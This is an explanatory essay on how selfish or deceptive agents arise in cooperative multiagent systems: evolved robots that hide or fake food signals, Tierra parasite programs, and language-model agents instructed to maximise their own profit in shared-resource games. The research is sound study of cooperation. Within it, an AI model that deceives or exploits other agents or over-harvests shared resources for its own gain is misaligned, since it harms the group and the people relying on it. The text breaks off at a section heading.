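# How self-interested agents emerge and spread in cooperative multiagent systems when resources are limited

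## What makes an agent self-interested, and how selfishness can spread

A multiagent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so the term covers simulated animals, robots, self-copying programs, yeast cells and AI assistants that run on large language models. In a cooperative multiagent system, the members start out acting for the benefit of the group, for example by revealing where food is, leaving enough fish in a lake for next month, or contributing to a common pool. A member that takes the benefits without doing its share usually does better than its neighbours, and if agents that do better produce more copies, its kind multiplies.

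Scarcity protected cooperators in a resource model and in experiments with yeast. This is some evidence against the expectation that shortages help selfishness spread because sharing is a greater sacrifice when there is little to go round. The question of whether scarcity encourages or limits selfishness connects research on these very different agents.

### Selfishness as behaviour

Biologists use "selfish" to describe the consequences of a behaviour, whereas in everyday speech it describes someone's character. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies social behaviours by their effect on the lifetime reproduction of the actor and the recipient. A behaviour is selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, and altruistic if the reverse is true. If both gain, it is mutual benefit, and if both lose, it is spite. Intentions play no part in this classification. The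 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of sterile worker insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts but are as altruistic as an animal can be, because they leave no offspring and spend their lives raising the queen's.

Game theorists use "self-interested" in a different sense. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that a self-interested agent has its own description of the states of the world it likes, and acts on that description. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2008) warns that the word does not imply that agents want to harm each other, "or even that they care only about themselves". An agent that likes states in which everyone prospers would count as self-interested and would also be a model cooperator.

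The behavioural definition works better for comparing a yeast cell with a language model, because an observer can apply it without knowing what either of them prefers, if they prefer anything. An agent is self-interested, or selfish, when its behaviour favours its own gain and leaves others worse off. A cooperator gives something up to benefit others, while a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up. These gains and losses are changes in fitness, the measure of success that determines how many copies an agent or a strategy leaves. Fitness is measured in offspring for a cell, and usually in points, energy or money for an artificial agent.

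### The first selfish agent, and the ones that follow

Selfishness emerges when the first selfish agent appears in a group that had none, and it spreads when the share of selfish agents grows. An experiment that begins with half its agents selfish can be good evidence about how selfishness spreads, but it provides no evidence about how it emerges.

An agent can become self-interested through mutation, a random change in a strategy during copying. For example, a monkey that inherits a faulty version of the tendency to give alarm calls keeps quiet when a predator comes, but still benefits from the calls of others. Agents can also learn to act selfishly. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents to collect apples by trial and error. Nobody programmed the agents to over-harvest. They moved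 at random at first, but as each got better at finding apples, they came to strip the orchard bare. People can also instruct agents to be selfish. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) placed a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit in a settled community of language-model agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used words such as "opportunistic" and "selfish" to prompt models to write strategies.

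Once selfish agents exist, their share can grow through reproduction, if they leave more offspring than cooperators do. It can also grow through payoff-biased imitation, in which agents copy the strategies of those that earn more. Willis and colleagues model imitation among users of AI assistants who compare results in pairs. The larger the other user's advantage, the more likely a user is to adopt that user's setup. In the apple orchard, neither process occurred. Each agent learned separately, from its own experience, and all of them learned to act selfishly. The selfish share might change over time in the same way in all these cases, but a ban on copying would stop imitation without affecting parallel learning.

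Reproduction and imitation are both forms of selection, the process by which successful variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces it to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of the population differ.
- Differential propagation: some variants leave more copies than others.
- Heredity: copies resemble their originals in how well they do.

The resemblance can come about in any way, and Lewontin explicitly allows for cultural inheritance, so a user who copies a neighbour's settings counts as that neighbour's offspring. The orchard learners don't fit the scheme, because no agent passes anything to another.

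Lewontin also denies that selection needs scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still increase its share. But hardship can change which variant wins. In a test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes, an RNA molecule resistant to a chemical inhibitor doubled every 2.0 minutes when the inhibitor was present, while the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. The same line of experiments produced a variant that copied faster than the original when its building blocks were in short supply. So selfishness can spread even when resources are plentiful, and the effect of a shortage depends on whether it changes the payoffs of selfish and cooperative behaviour by different amounts.

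### The public goods game

A public good is a benefit that some agents pay to produce and all can enjoy. In the standard model, each of n agents holds one unit. Cooperators put theirs into a pot and defectors keep theirs. The pot grows by a factor k, and all n agents share it equally, whether they paid in or not. If n_c agents cooperate, then in the version that Willis and colleagues use,

payoff = n_c k/n, plus 1 for a defector.

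Take a group of four and a factor of 2.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 0.5, because it keeps its unit and loses only the half unit it would have got back from the pot. The other three lose half a unit each, so the group loses 1 overall. In the general formula from *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012), an agent gains c(1 − r/n) by defecting, whatever the others do, where c is the contribution, r the multiplier and n the group size. As long as r lies between 1 and n, this is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. With the same multiplier, an agent in a bigger group gains more by defecting.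 Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, in *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*, describe the game as a prisoner's dilemma for any number of players, and the textbook prediction is that nobody contributes.

### How fast the selfish share grows

To get from payoffs to a changing population, suppose that a very large number of agents meet in random groups of four, and let x be the selfish share. The replicator equation is

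dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_S − f_C),

where f_S and f_C are the average payoffs of selfish agents and cooperators. Whichever kind earns more gains ground. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow while either kind is rare and fastest when they are evenly matched in number.

*Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) shows that, without added rewards, the payoff gap in this game does not depend on x. With four agents and a factor of 2, defectors are ahead by 0.5. The gap in the table is a full unit because it compares defectors with cooperators in the same group. Across the whole population, both kinds meet the same mix of partners on average, but a cooperator also gets back half a unit from its own contribution.

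With a constant payoff gap of 0.5, the odds x/(1 − x) grow by a factor of e every two time units. Starting from 1%, the selfish share reaches 50% after ln(99)/0.5, or about 9.2 time units, and 99% after another 9.2. Selfish agents earn more than cooperators throughout, but as they spread, the mean payoff, 2 − x, falls from 1.99 to 1.5 and then to 1.01, about half its starting value. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, states more generally that selection keeps lowering average fitness in a mixed population without any special protection for cooperators. Selection would raise average fitness if each agent's fitness were independent of the other agents, but here it depends on how many of them are selfish.

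The length of a time unit depends on how quickly payoffs turn into copies. For cells, a unit might be a generation. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* interprets the same dynamics as individuals imitating more successful ones, so for users who compare results and copy what works, a unit might be a week.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it can resist invasion, meaning that no other strategy that starts out rare can increase its share. Universal cooperation is not stable, since a lone defector gets 2.5 when cooperators elsewhere get 2. If everyone defects, a lone cooperator gets 0.5 while the others get about 1, so universal defection is stable. These results assume a very large population. In a small one, a single defector can die out by chance before it leaves any copies, or a single cooperator's descendants can take over. Nowak therefore also considers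 the probability that one mutant's descendants take over.

### Resource limits and the tragedy of the commons

A resource limit is a cap on what agents can divide among themselves. The resource may be a fixed supply, such as a pile of food that isn't replenished, or a stock that regrows slowly, such as fish or grass. It may also be a budget, such as the energy a robot uses, the money an assistant must earn to keep running, or the memory available for copies of a program. When space limits the number of agents, each extra copy of one kind displaces another agent.

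A common-pool resource has a stock that agents can deplete, whereas the public goods game has none. Perolat and colleagues identify such resources as ones where agents cannot easily exclude one another and whatever one agent takes is lost to the rest. They also distinguish the stock from the flow it yields, because taking too much today leaves less to take tomorrow.

In a simple example of Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, four agents share a stock of 16, the most the environment can hold. In each round, a restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock and an intensive one takes a quarter. If all four show restraint, they take 2 each and the remaining 8 grows back to 16, so they can continue indefinitely. If one harvests intensively, it takes 4, only 6 remains, and the stock recovers to 13.5. If all four harvest intensively, they take everything in the first round and the stock never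 recovers.

Now suppose the lone over-harvester carries on and the others never react. By the thirteenth round its harvest has dropped below the 2 units it would have got by holding back, and by the last round it is near 1.8. Over the game's twenty rounds it still comes out ahead, with about 46 units instead of 40, but an agent with a long enough future would do better to hold back. Copying within the group would still favour the over-harvester, because it takes exactly twice as much as each of its neighbours in every round, and imitators compare agents with each other, not with what they would have harvested if everyone had held back.

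In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin made "the tragedy of the commons" the usual name for this kind of ruin, using the example of herders on a shared pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Perolat and colleagues describe the economic prediction that agents without binding rules will keep taking as long as their gain exceeds their share of the damage. They also note that human communities often organise themselves well enough to avoid this outcome.

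The tragedy of the commons also makes it harder to tell cause from effect. When a resource regrows, selfishness can cause scarcity as well as result from it, so finding the two together is weak evidence of which came first. Experiments in which researchers set the resource level themselves are more informative.

### What protects cooperation

Under the replicator equation alone, cooperators would die out. Nowak lists five mechanisms that can prevent this, each with a condition on b, the benefit to the recipient, and c, the cost to the helper.

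| Protection | How it works | Condition | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same trait | relatedness > c/b | Siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) do not |
| Reciprocity | The same two agents meet again and can repay in kind | chance of another meeting > c/b | Above 1/3 |
| Reputation | Agents withhold help from known defectors | chance of knowing a partner's reputation > c/b | Above 1/3 |
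| Spatial clustering | Cooperators live side by side and help each other | b/c > average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + (maximum group size / number of groups) | Maximum group size below twice the number of groups |

The formulas are for idealised models (the last one assumes weak selection and groups that rarely split), so we shouldn't expect them to describe a robot swarm exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a condition they share, which is that altruism can evolve only if those who receive help are more likely than average to be helpers themselves. In its example, two altruists get 11 each, two selfish agents get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish agent gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, selfish agents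 average 12.5 and altruists 5.5. If agents always pair with their own type, altruists get 11 and selfish agents 5.

Group selection is the spread of a trait because groups that have it do better than groups that do not. It is the most disputed of the five. Defectors still reproduce faster inside any mixed group, and individuals usually reproduce faster than groups do. Critics in the 1960s therefore argued that a selfish mutant would undermine a cooperative group long before competition between groups had an effect. Later versions of the theory turned out to be mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most, if not all, cases, but the dispute continues. Lewontin describes two cases in fungi with different outcomes. In one, defective mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, crowd out the normal ones. In the other, a similar variant also spreads inside cells, but any fungus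 left with only that variant dies, and the two pressures balance.

Artificial agents have only the protections that their environment supplies. The agents that Willis and colleagues study are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot build reputations or retaliate against a particular defector.

### Measuring how the group does

Collective welfare usually means total payoff. Willis and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is the worst total possible in a game and 1 is the best. In the public goods example, a group with one defector scores 0.75. In their common-pool game, agents reach the best total by showing restraint in every round but the last, when they all deplete the stock together, so the best total does not always require cooperation to the end.

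Equality measures how evenly agents share that total. Perolat and colleagues compute it as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality:

E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs i, j) / (2N × total payoff),

where R_i is what agent i earned, N is the number of agents, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. The group with one defector has an equality of 1 − 6/56, or about 0.89. A group of four defectors scores a perfect 1, just like a group of four cooperators, so equality on its own cannot tell the best outcome from the worst.

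When a resource can run out, researchers also measure how long it lasts. Perolat and colleagues use the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is low if they use up the resource early. Piatti and colleagues count the months before the stock collapses, up to twelve. In one of their settings, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles up to that limit. Five fishers can together take 50 tons every month, or 600 in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the catch is perfectly equal, but the lake is empty and they get only 100 tons in total.

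## Foragers and robots that stop sharing information about food

Yamada and Sakama (2013), in *Evolution of Self-Interested Agents*, simulated a society in which every agent started out telling the others where food was. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which scores agents, copies the genomes of the high scorers with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. In time, selfish agents that kept food locations to themselves emerged and spread.

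Yamada and Sakama describe the environments as "resource-restrictive" and compare the process to nature and human society. Their abstract leaves out the layout of the world, the contents of the genome, the scoring rule, the food supply and the share of agents that turned selfish. Without the scoring rule, we can't tell how surprising the result is. If the algorithm ranked agents by how much each had eaten, a mutation for silence would spread wherever silence brought in more food, and it is hard to see how the experiment could have come out differently. The same result would be surprising if the algorithm ranked whole groups. We also can't attribute the selfishness to a food shortage unless a society with plenty of food kept sharing, and the abstract mentions no such comparison.

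Sakama went on to study agents that also spread false information. In *Evolution of Self-interested Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Shimoji and Sakama (2014) had agents share information while they searched together for objects. Agents that did not cooperate, or even acted dishonestly to increase their own profits, earned high profits when there were many cooperators. This makes sense, since free riders rely on other agents' tips and liars need listeners who act on what they hear. But whether selfish agents multiply depends on whether they earn more than cooperators do. In the public goods game, defectors also earn more when cooperators are common, but they earn more than cooperators even when cooperators are few.

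The pair returned to the subject in *Multiagent Collaborative Search with Self-Interested Agents* (2015). Sakama's project report for the same year, *不誠実なエージェントに関する研究* ("Research on dishonest agents"), describes simulations with free riders, which used other agents' information, and liars, which sent out false information. Unexpectedly, their presence raised the profit of the whole society. The report does not explain why, but one possibility is that honest tips send too many searchers to the same place, while agents that ignore the group cover new ground. The project's final report, *A study on dishonest agents*, lists work on conditions that would limit the increase of selfish agents, so Sakama did not treat them as harmless in general.

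### What a finder loses by telling the others

A made-up example shows why the resource limit matters. Four agents can each eat up to 3 units of food, and one of them finds a patch. If it tells the others, all four share the patch equally; otherwise, it eats alone and the others find nothing.

| Food in the patch | Finder eats if it tells | Finder eats if it keeps quiet | Cost of telling | Gain to the other three together |
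|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

At a patch of 12 there is enough for everyone, and telling costs the finder nothing. At a patch of 6, telling leaves it with 1.5 units where silence would have given it 3. For a patch of F units the cost is

min(3, F) − min(3, F/4),

which is highest when there is exactly enough for one. In smaller patches the finder has less to lose, although it still gives up three quarters of its meal.

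As the patch shrinks from 12 units to 3, telling the others about it also helps them less. Under Nowak's kinship condition, with the combined gains of all three listeners as the benefit, telling is favored only if relatedness exceeds 1/9 for a patch of 9 units, 1/3 for 6 units and 1 for 3 units. At 3 units, even clones, whose relatedness is 1, would only break even.

In this example, a worse shortage makes silence more tempting but less harmful to the group as a whole. If the finder keeps quiet about a patch of 6, half the food goes uneaten, whereas keeping quiet about a patch of 3 wastes nothing and only changes who eats.

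Agents may not signal honestly even when food is plentiful. If the four agents compete only with each other to leave copies, a finder that shares food with its three rivals lowers its own chances, even at a patch of 12. In a population of a thousand this hardly matters, because the three listeners are a tiny share of the finder's competitors. The example also ignores the possibility that the listeners might share food with the finder later.

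### Honest and misleading lights

Yamada and Sakama cite two experiments by a group of roboticists and biologists in Lausanne, who published the designs in full. In both experiments, robots looked for food in a space too small for all of them to feed at once.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at random positions in a square arena with 3-metre sides. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under one of them and using its floor sensors. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost one if it was on the poison disc. Each colony of ten went through ten one-minute trials.

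Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy, but it could attract other robots to compete for space around the food. Only eight of the ten robots could fit there at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. The food never ran out, and the shortage of space was fairly mild. If the ten robots had taken equal turns, each would still have fed 80% of the time.

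A small neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs (four directions of red light, four of blue, and one sensor each for food and poison) and three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the lamp. The genome set the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs. These strengths were random at the start, so the first robots could not yet move or signal usefully. The researchers evolved 100 colonies in simulation for 500 generations and repeated the experiment in 20 independent lines. Physical robots loaded with an evolved genome behaved like the simulated ones.

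The experiment compared colonies of ten clones with colonies of ten robots drawn at random from the population. It also compared selecting the best 20% of all 1,000 robots as parents of the next generation with selecting the members of the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, the researchers also evolved control robots whose blue lights were disabled.

| | Best individuals breed | Best colonies breed |
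|---|---|---|
| Colonies of clones | Honest signals; better than without lights | Honest signals; better than without lights |
| Colonies of unrelated robots | Misleading signals; worse than without lights | Honest signals; better than without lights |

When the best colonies of clones bred, the robots in 12 of the 20 lines lit up near the food and moved towards blue light. In the other eight lines they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they moved away from blue light. The lines that marked the food scored higher on average (259.6 against 197.0), probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when the crowd hides the red light of the food. None of the lines that marked the poison switched to marking the food in the last 200 generations. Selection kept the inferior system in place because a robot that changed its signal while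 the others kept their old response would have misled its own colony.

Either kinship or selection between colonies was enough to produce honest signals, but warnings about poison were weaker with only one of them. Among robots that marked the poison, clones under colony selection lit up 82.3% of the time they detected it, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

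In all 20 lines of unrelated robots competing as individuals, the robots tended to light up far from the food. To test how robots responded to light, Floreano and colleagues placed each one 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot and checked after ten time steps whether it had moved closer. In 17 of the 20 lines, robots still tended to approach. The lights led them away from food, and their colonies did worse than colonies with no lights at all. The researchers call these signals deceptive, but the term describes only their effect, since a robot controlled by a single layer of 30 connections is too simple to plan a deception.

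Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, discuss this experiment as a prominent example of communication arising without explicit reward. They conclude from this and similar studies that communication systems evolve to give a population an advantage over one that cannot communicate. The unrelated robots that competed as individuals are a counterexample. They evolved to mislead each other, though the experiment did not explicitly reward either honest or misleading signals, and they would have been better off without lamps.

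Every version of the experiment had eight places at the food, so the shortage of room cannot by itself explain why some robots helped and others misled. The versions differed in whether a robot's genome benefited when its neighbours fed. If a clone gives up its place, the robot that takes it may carry the same genome. Under colony selection, a robot's chance of breeding depends on the whole colony's score. An unrelated robot under individual selection gains in neither way by making room.

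### How random light gave the food away

Oddly, many robots kept approaching lights that led them away from food. Floreano and colleagues suspected that the habit dated from an earlier stage, when blue light had happened to be a good guide to food. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the process generation by generation. They used the same kind of arena, but only unrelated robots under individual selection.

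In one version, the robots had no control over their lamps, which came on at random half the time. As the robots evolved to find food and stay there, they gathered around it, so in every generation after the second, blue light was significantly brighter near the food than elsewhere. After generation 9, robots moved towards the blue light. Feeding robots were therefore helping others find food just by staying near it. Mitri and colleagues call such a by-product a cue, and reserve "signal" for behaviour that selection has shaped to regulate what others learn.

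To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them from brightest to darkest in blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the next brightest and so on, until the robot reached it. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the direction of the food is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

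and the information in the light is

I = (H_max − H)/H_max.

H_max is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. The value of I therefore ranges from 0, when the light gives no information about which quadrant the food is in, to 1, when it identifies the quadrant with certainty.

In the other version, the genome controlled the lamp. The robots again began by lighting up about half the time wherever they were, and information rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. A robot would get the same value if the food lay in its brightest quadrant 52% of the time, about twice as often as chance, and in each of the other three 16% of the time.

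After this peak, selection began to favor robots that lit up less near the food, because a lit robot drew others and risked losing its place. A robot that stayed dark was more likely to feed undisturbed and finish among the 200 that bred. Information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots consistently lit up less often near the food than near the poison and, in all but one generation, less often than in the open arena.

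The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. Mitri and colleagues propose that hiding information became less useful as more robots did it. As feeding robots dimmed their lamps, blue light became a poorer guide to food. Robots that followed it gained less, so the attraction to blue light weakened. A robot that did light up at the food then drew a smaller crowd and lost fewer points as a result. Meanwhile, mutations kept producing robots that lit up near food, and eventually selection removed them only as fast as they appeared. The amount of information about food settled at a low level after about 50 to 100 generations.

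Several measurements fit this account. Average attraction to blue light was 0.06 between generation 36 and the end, on a scale from −1 (a robot always moves away from the light) to 1 (it always approaches). When the lamps were random, the average was 0.2. Selection against lighting up near food also tended to be stronger in generations when robots were more attracted to blue light. The whole explanation depends on this correlation, but it was weak, averaging 0.13 and reaching significance in only 11 of the 20 lines.

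The researchers also made mutation and recombination a hundred times rarer from generation 250 onward. The robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light was no less informative about the food's location. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and gathered more densely around the food, which made up for each robot lighting up less often.

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. Their responses to other robots' lights also varied widely. Nearly a third moved away from blue light, and more than a third were at least twice as attracted to it as the average robot. The experiment did not reward robots for helping others. Those that often lit up near food persisted because so few robots still followed the light that revealing the food did them little harm.

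### Foragers whose food has to grow back

In the Lausanne arena, food never ran out and robots never died, so selfish robots could at worst lower their colony's score. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (2011), Montanier and Bredeche studied a population that could starve. They simulated 100 robots and 800 food items, each containing up to 50 units of energy. A robot used one unit per time step and could store up to 800. A neural network controlled each robot's movement and the proportion of a food item it ate.

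Whatever a robot left of an item did not stay there for others. The item disappeared and returned after a delay,

delay = (energy eaten/50) × maximum delay.

With a maximum delay of 200 steps, a robot that ate all 50 units made the item unavailable for 200 steps, and one that ate 30 made it unavailable for 120. Eating less therefore helped other robots by shortening their wait. The researchers measured a robot's altruistic sacrifice as the energy it could have eaten and stored but did not. If it had room for all 50 units but ate 30, it gave up 20.

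They tested 16 maximum delays between 25 and 400 steps. If robots could eat every item the moment it came back, then each time step the 800 items would supply at most 40,000 units divided by the maximum delay. That is 1,600 units when the maximum delay is 25, 400 when it is 100, and 100 when it is 400. To stay alive, 100 robots need exactly 100 units per time step, but they have to travel and will miss some items, so the world could not support them all at the longest delay.

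The robots evolved without being scored. Each robot broadcast slightly mutated copies of its genome to nearby robots as it moved around, and stored the genomes it received. At the end of a lifetime it deleted its own genome and picked a stored one at random. A genome therefore had to reach other robots to survive, and finding food helped only because a robot with an empty battery stopped and lost its genome. The stopped robot then waited, with a little energy, for a new genome from a passing robot. This might seem to favour greed, because a starved neighbour could take on the genome of any robot that came within range.

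Restraint still evolved. Montanier and Bredeche ran each delay 600 times for 800 generations. At maximum delays below 100 steps, robots typically ate nearly everything they could, but from 100 steps upwards they consistently left energy uneaten. Slower regrowth thus produced more restrained robots, the opposite of what the food-patch example would suggest. Beyond that threshold, even harsher conditions reduced the number of active robots without making the remaining ones much more altruistic.

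Kinship probably explains much of this. Robots passed genomes only a short distance and copied them with little change, so a robot's neighbours were often its relatives. When a robot left energy uneaten, the food came back sooner and was likely to feed a robot with a similar genome. To strengthen the effect, the researchers replaced the random choice of genome at the end of a lifetime with a tournament, in which each robot compared three stored genomes and took the one most like its previous genome. This roughly doubled the level of altruism at maximum delays of both 200 and 400 steps.

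It did not help the population, however. Fewer robots remained active than under random choice, and about as many runs ended in extinction. In another test, Montanier and Bredeche evolved robots for 1,000 generations at a maximum delay of 400, then cut the maximum to 200. For a short time the robots became greedier and more of them survived. Then altruism gradually increased again and the number of active robots fell. The researchers had designed the world so that selfish behaviour would lead to extinction, and complete greed might well have done so. But the robots evolved more restraint than was good for survival, and the researchers write that they do not fully understand why. They suspect that the algorithm trades some survival for stable lines of descent.

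An individual's sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to collective welfare. A robot that leaves food uneaten meets the test for altruism whether or not another robot needed the food. If it then starves, the group has lost a member and may have gained nothing.

### What the researchers built in

In all these experiments, the researchers decided where selfish behaviour could appear by giving the agents the means for it, though they did not program the behaviour itself. The Lausanne robots had a connection from their food sensor to their lamp, and Montanier and Bredeche's robots had an output for how much to eat. Yamada and Sakama's agents must have had some heritable way of withholding information.

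Floreano and colleagues also decided who would gain from shared information. When they let the best individuals breed in colonies of unrelated robots, a robot gained nothing by helping others succeed. It is unsurprising that robots stopped revealing where food was under that rule. Robots also kept following lights that misled them, and hiding information weakened the pressure to hide it. These results are more surprising because no one had written them into the rules.

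Engineers nonetheless score robots one by one because each robot's contribution to the group's result is hard to calculate. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that the obvious remedy is to reward each robot for this contribution, but that calculating it exactly means considering every possible subset of the group. Ten robots have 1,024 subsets, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Designers therefore use something a robot can measure for itself, such as the food it has eaten. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between this measure and the group's interest can lead the whole swarm to a worse result, and that competition can also degrade the robots' communication. A high degree of relatedness among the robots can partly compensate.

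The researchers also chose different starting points, which affects what "emergence" means in each study. Yamada and Sakama began with agents designed to share, so the silent agents that appeared were departing from an established practice. Mitri and colleagues began with random genomes. Their robots helped each other by accident at first, but this ended soon after it began to put them at any disadvantage. They had never had a cooperative strategy, so the result only resembles a breakdown of cooperation. Montanier and Bredeche's robots also started with random behaviour, but altruism emerged.

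Group performance can also decline without selfishness. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* (2026), researchers evolved single agents to perform chemotaxis, or steering by the concentration of a chemical, and then placed their clones in groups. In later stages of evolution, the agents still did well alone, but groups of their clones did worse because the agents' movements had become less closely tied to what they sensed. These agents had evolved alone, with no neighbours to exploit, but someone looking only at the falling group score could easily have mistaken the decline for the spread of selfish behaviour.

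Only Montanier and Bredeche varied scarcity, and their robots showed restraint once food regrew slowly enough. They cite an experiment by Connelly, Beckmann and McKinley (2010) in which, by contrast, contributions to a public good evolved when resources were plentiful. Different kinds of shortage may explain some of this disagreement. A robot that hides food from its neighbours keeps a place at the food that another would have taken but doesn't use the food up, whereas a robot that eats an entire slow-growing item leaves less for everyone nearby, including its own relatives.

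In both Lausanne experiments, only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once. Because neither experiment varied this limit, the silent and misleading robots are good evidence that selfishness can evolve under a mild shortage, but weak evidence that the shortage caused it. A direct test would enlarge the feeding area until all ten unrelated robots fit comfortably, then check whether they still evolve to hide their lights.

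## Self-replicating programs that live off others' code and energy

In the robot experiments, the researchers wrote the procedure that copied genomes, but in some artificial-life experiments the agents copy themselves. Each agent is a short computer program that leaves offspring only if running its code produces another copy of that code in memory. Researchers don't have to write a fitness score, because Lewontin's three conditions for selection hold once programs copy themselves with occasional errors and some do so faster than others.

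The biologist Thomas Ray built an early world of this kind, called Tierra, around 1990. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their space. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and the programs take short turns running. Once they fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that produce errors move up the queue. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code.

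### How a shorter program came to depend on its neighbours

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, reserves a block of that size and calls a copying routine in its own code. The markers are patterns of four instructions that do nothing, written here as binary digits. The copying routine starts with 1100, and the program ends with 1110.

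A single mutation can turn the first pattern into the second. The program's search for its end then stops at the copying routine, and it calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those first 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

The offspring still contains the call to that routine, and the search for the marker usually extends 200 to 400 instructions. If a complete program is within range, the short program runs its neighbour's routine and reproduces. Ray calls these short programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that they multiplied almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy.

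The copying routine works like a public good. A host that carries it has to copy 35 extra instructions every time it reproduces, while a parasite uses the host's routine without copying it. This doesn't slow the host down, because the parasite runs the routine on its own processor. Parasites do harm by taking up limited memory, which makes the reaper delete other programs to make room. But the ancestor is a cooperator only in a weak sense, because it carries the routine for its own use and its neighbours benefit by accident. The Lausanne robots similarly benefited from the lights of others that happened to be feeding.

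Ray did not write parasitism into the programs or put parasites in the starting population, but some of his design choices helped parasites. He let programs run each other's code, and he chose how to divide processor time among them. Equal slices give short programs an advantage, which disappears if slices are proportional to program length. In the communities whose ecology Ray studied in detail, the setting favoured short programs.

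Unlike defectors in the public goods game, Tierra's parasites lost their advantage when hosts became scarce, because most parasites then had no copying routine within range. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died off, and then the hosts recovered. Ray found that with mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

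### Resistance and further exploitation

With mutation enabled, hosts also evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two resistant hosts of 79 instructions, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. Later, parasites of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against a resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it.

Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor instead of returning control to the parasite's own code. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

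The programs that remained were closely related, and some evolved to depend on each other. A type with 61 instructions could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on code at the end of its neighbour to pass control back to it. Ray suggests that this arrangement spread because it allowed programs to be shorter. Kinship had helped cooperation start, but it didn't keep out the unrelated cheaters that appeared later. These had only 27 instructions and sat between two cooperating programs, where they captured control as it passed.

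Tierra has no obvious measure of collective welfare, since the programs produce nothing except more programs, but Ray did measure diversity. He ran hosts of 20 sizes together without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated this with a parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that exploitation can stop the fastest copiers from crowding out the others.

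### Random code and an instruction for theft

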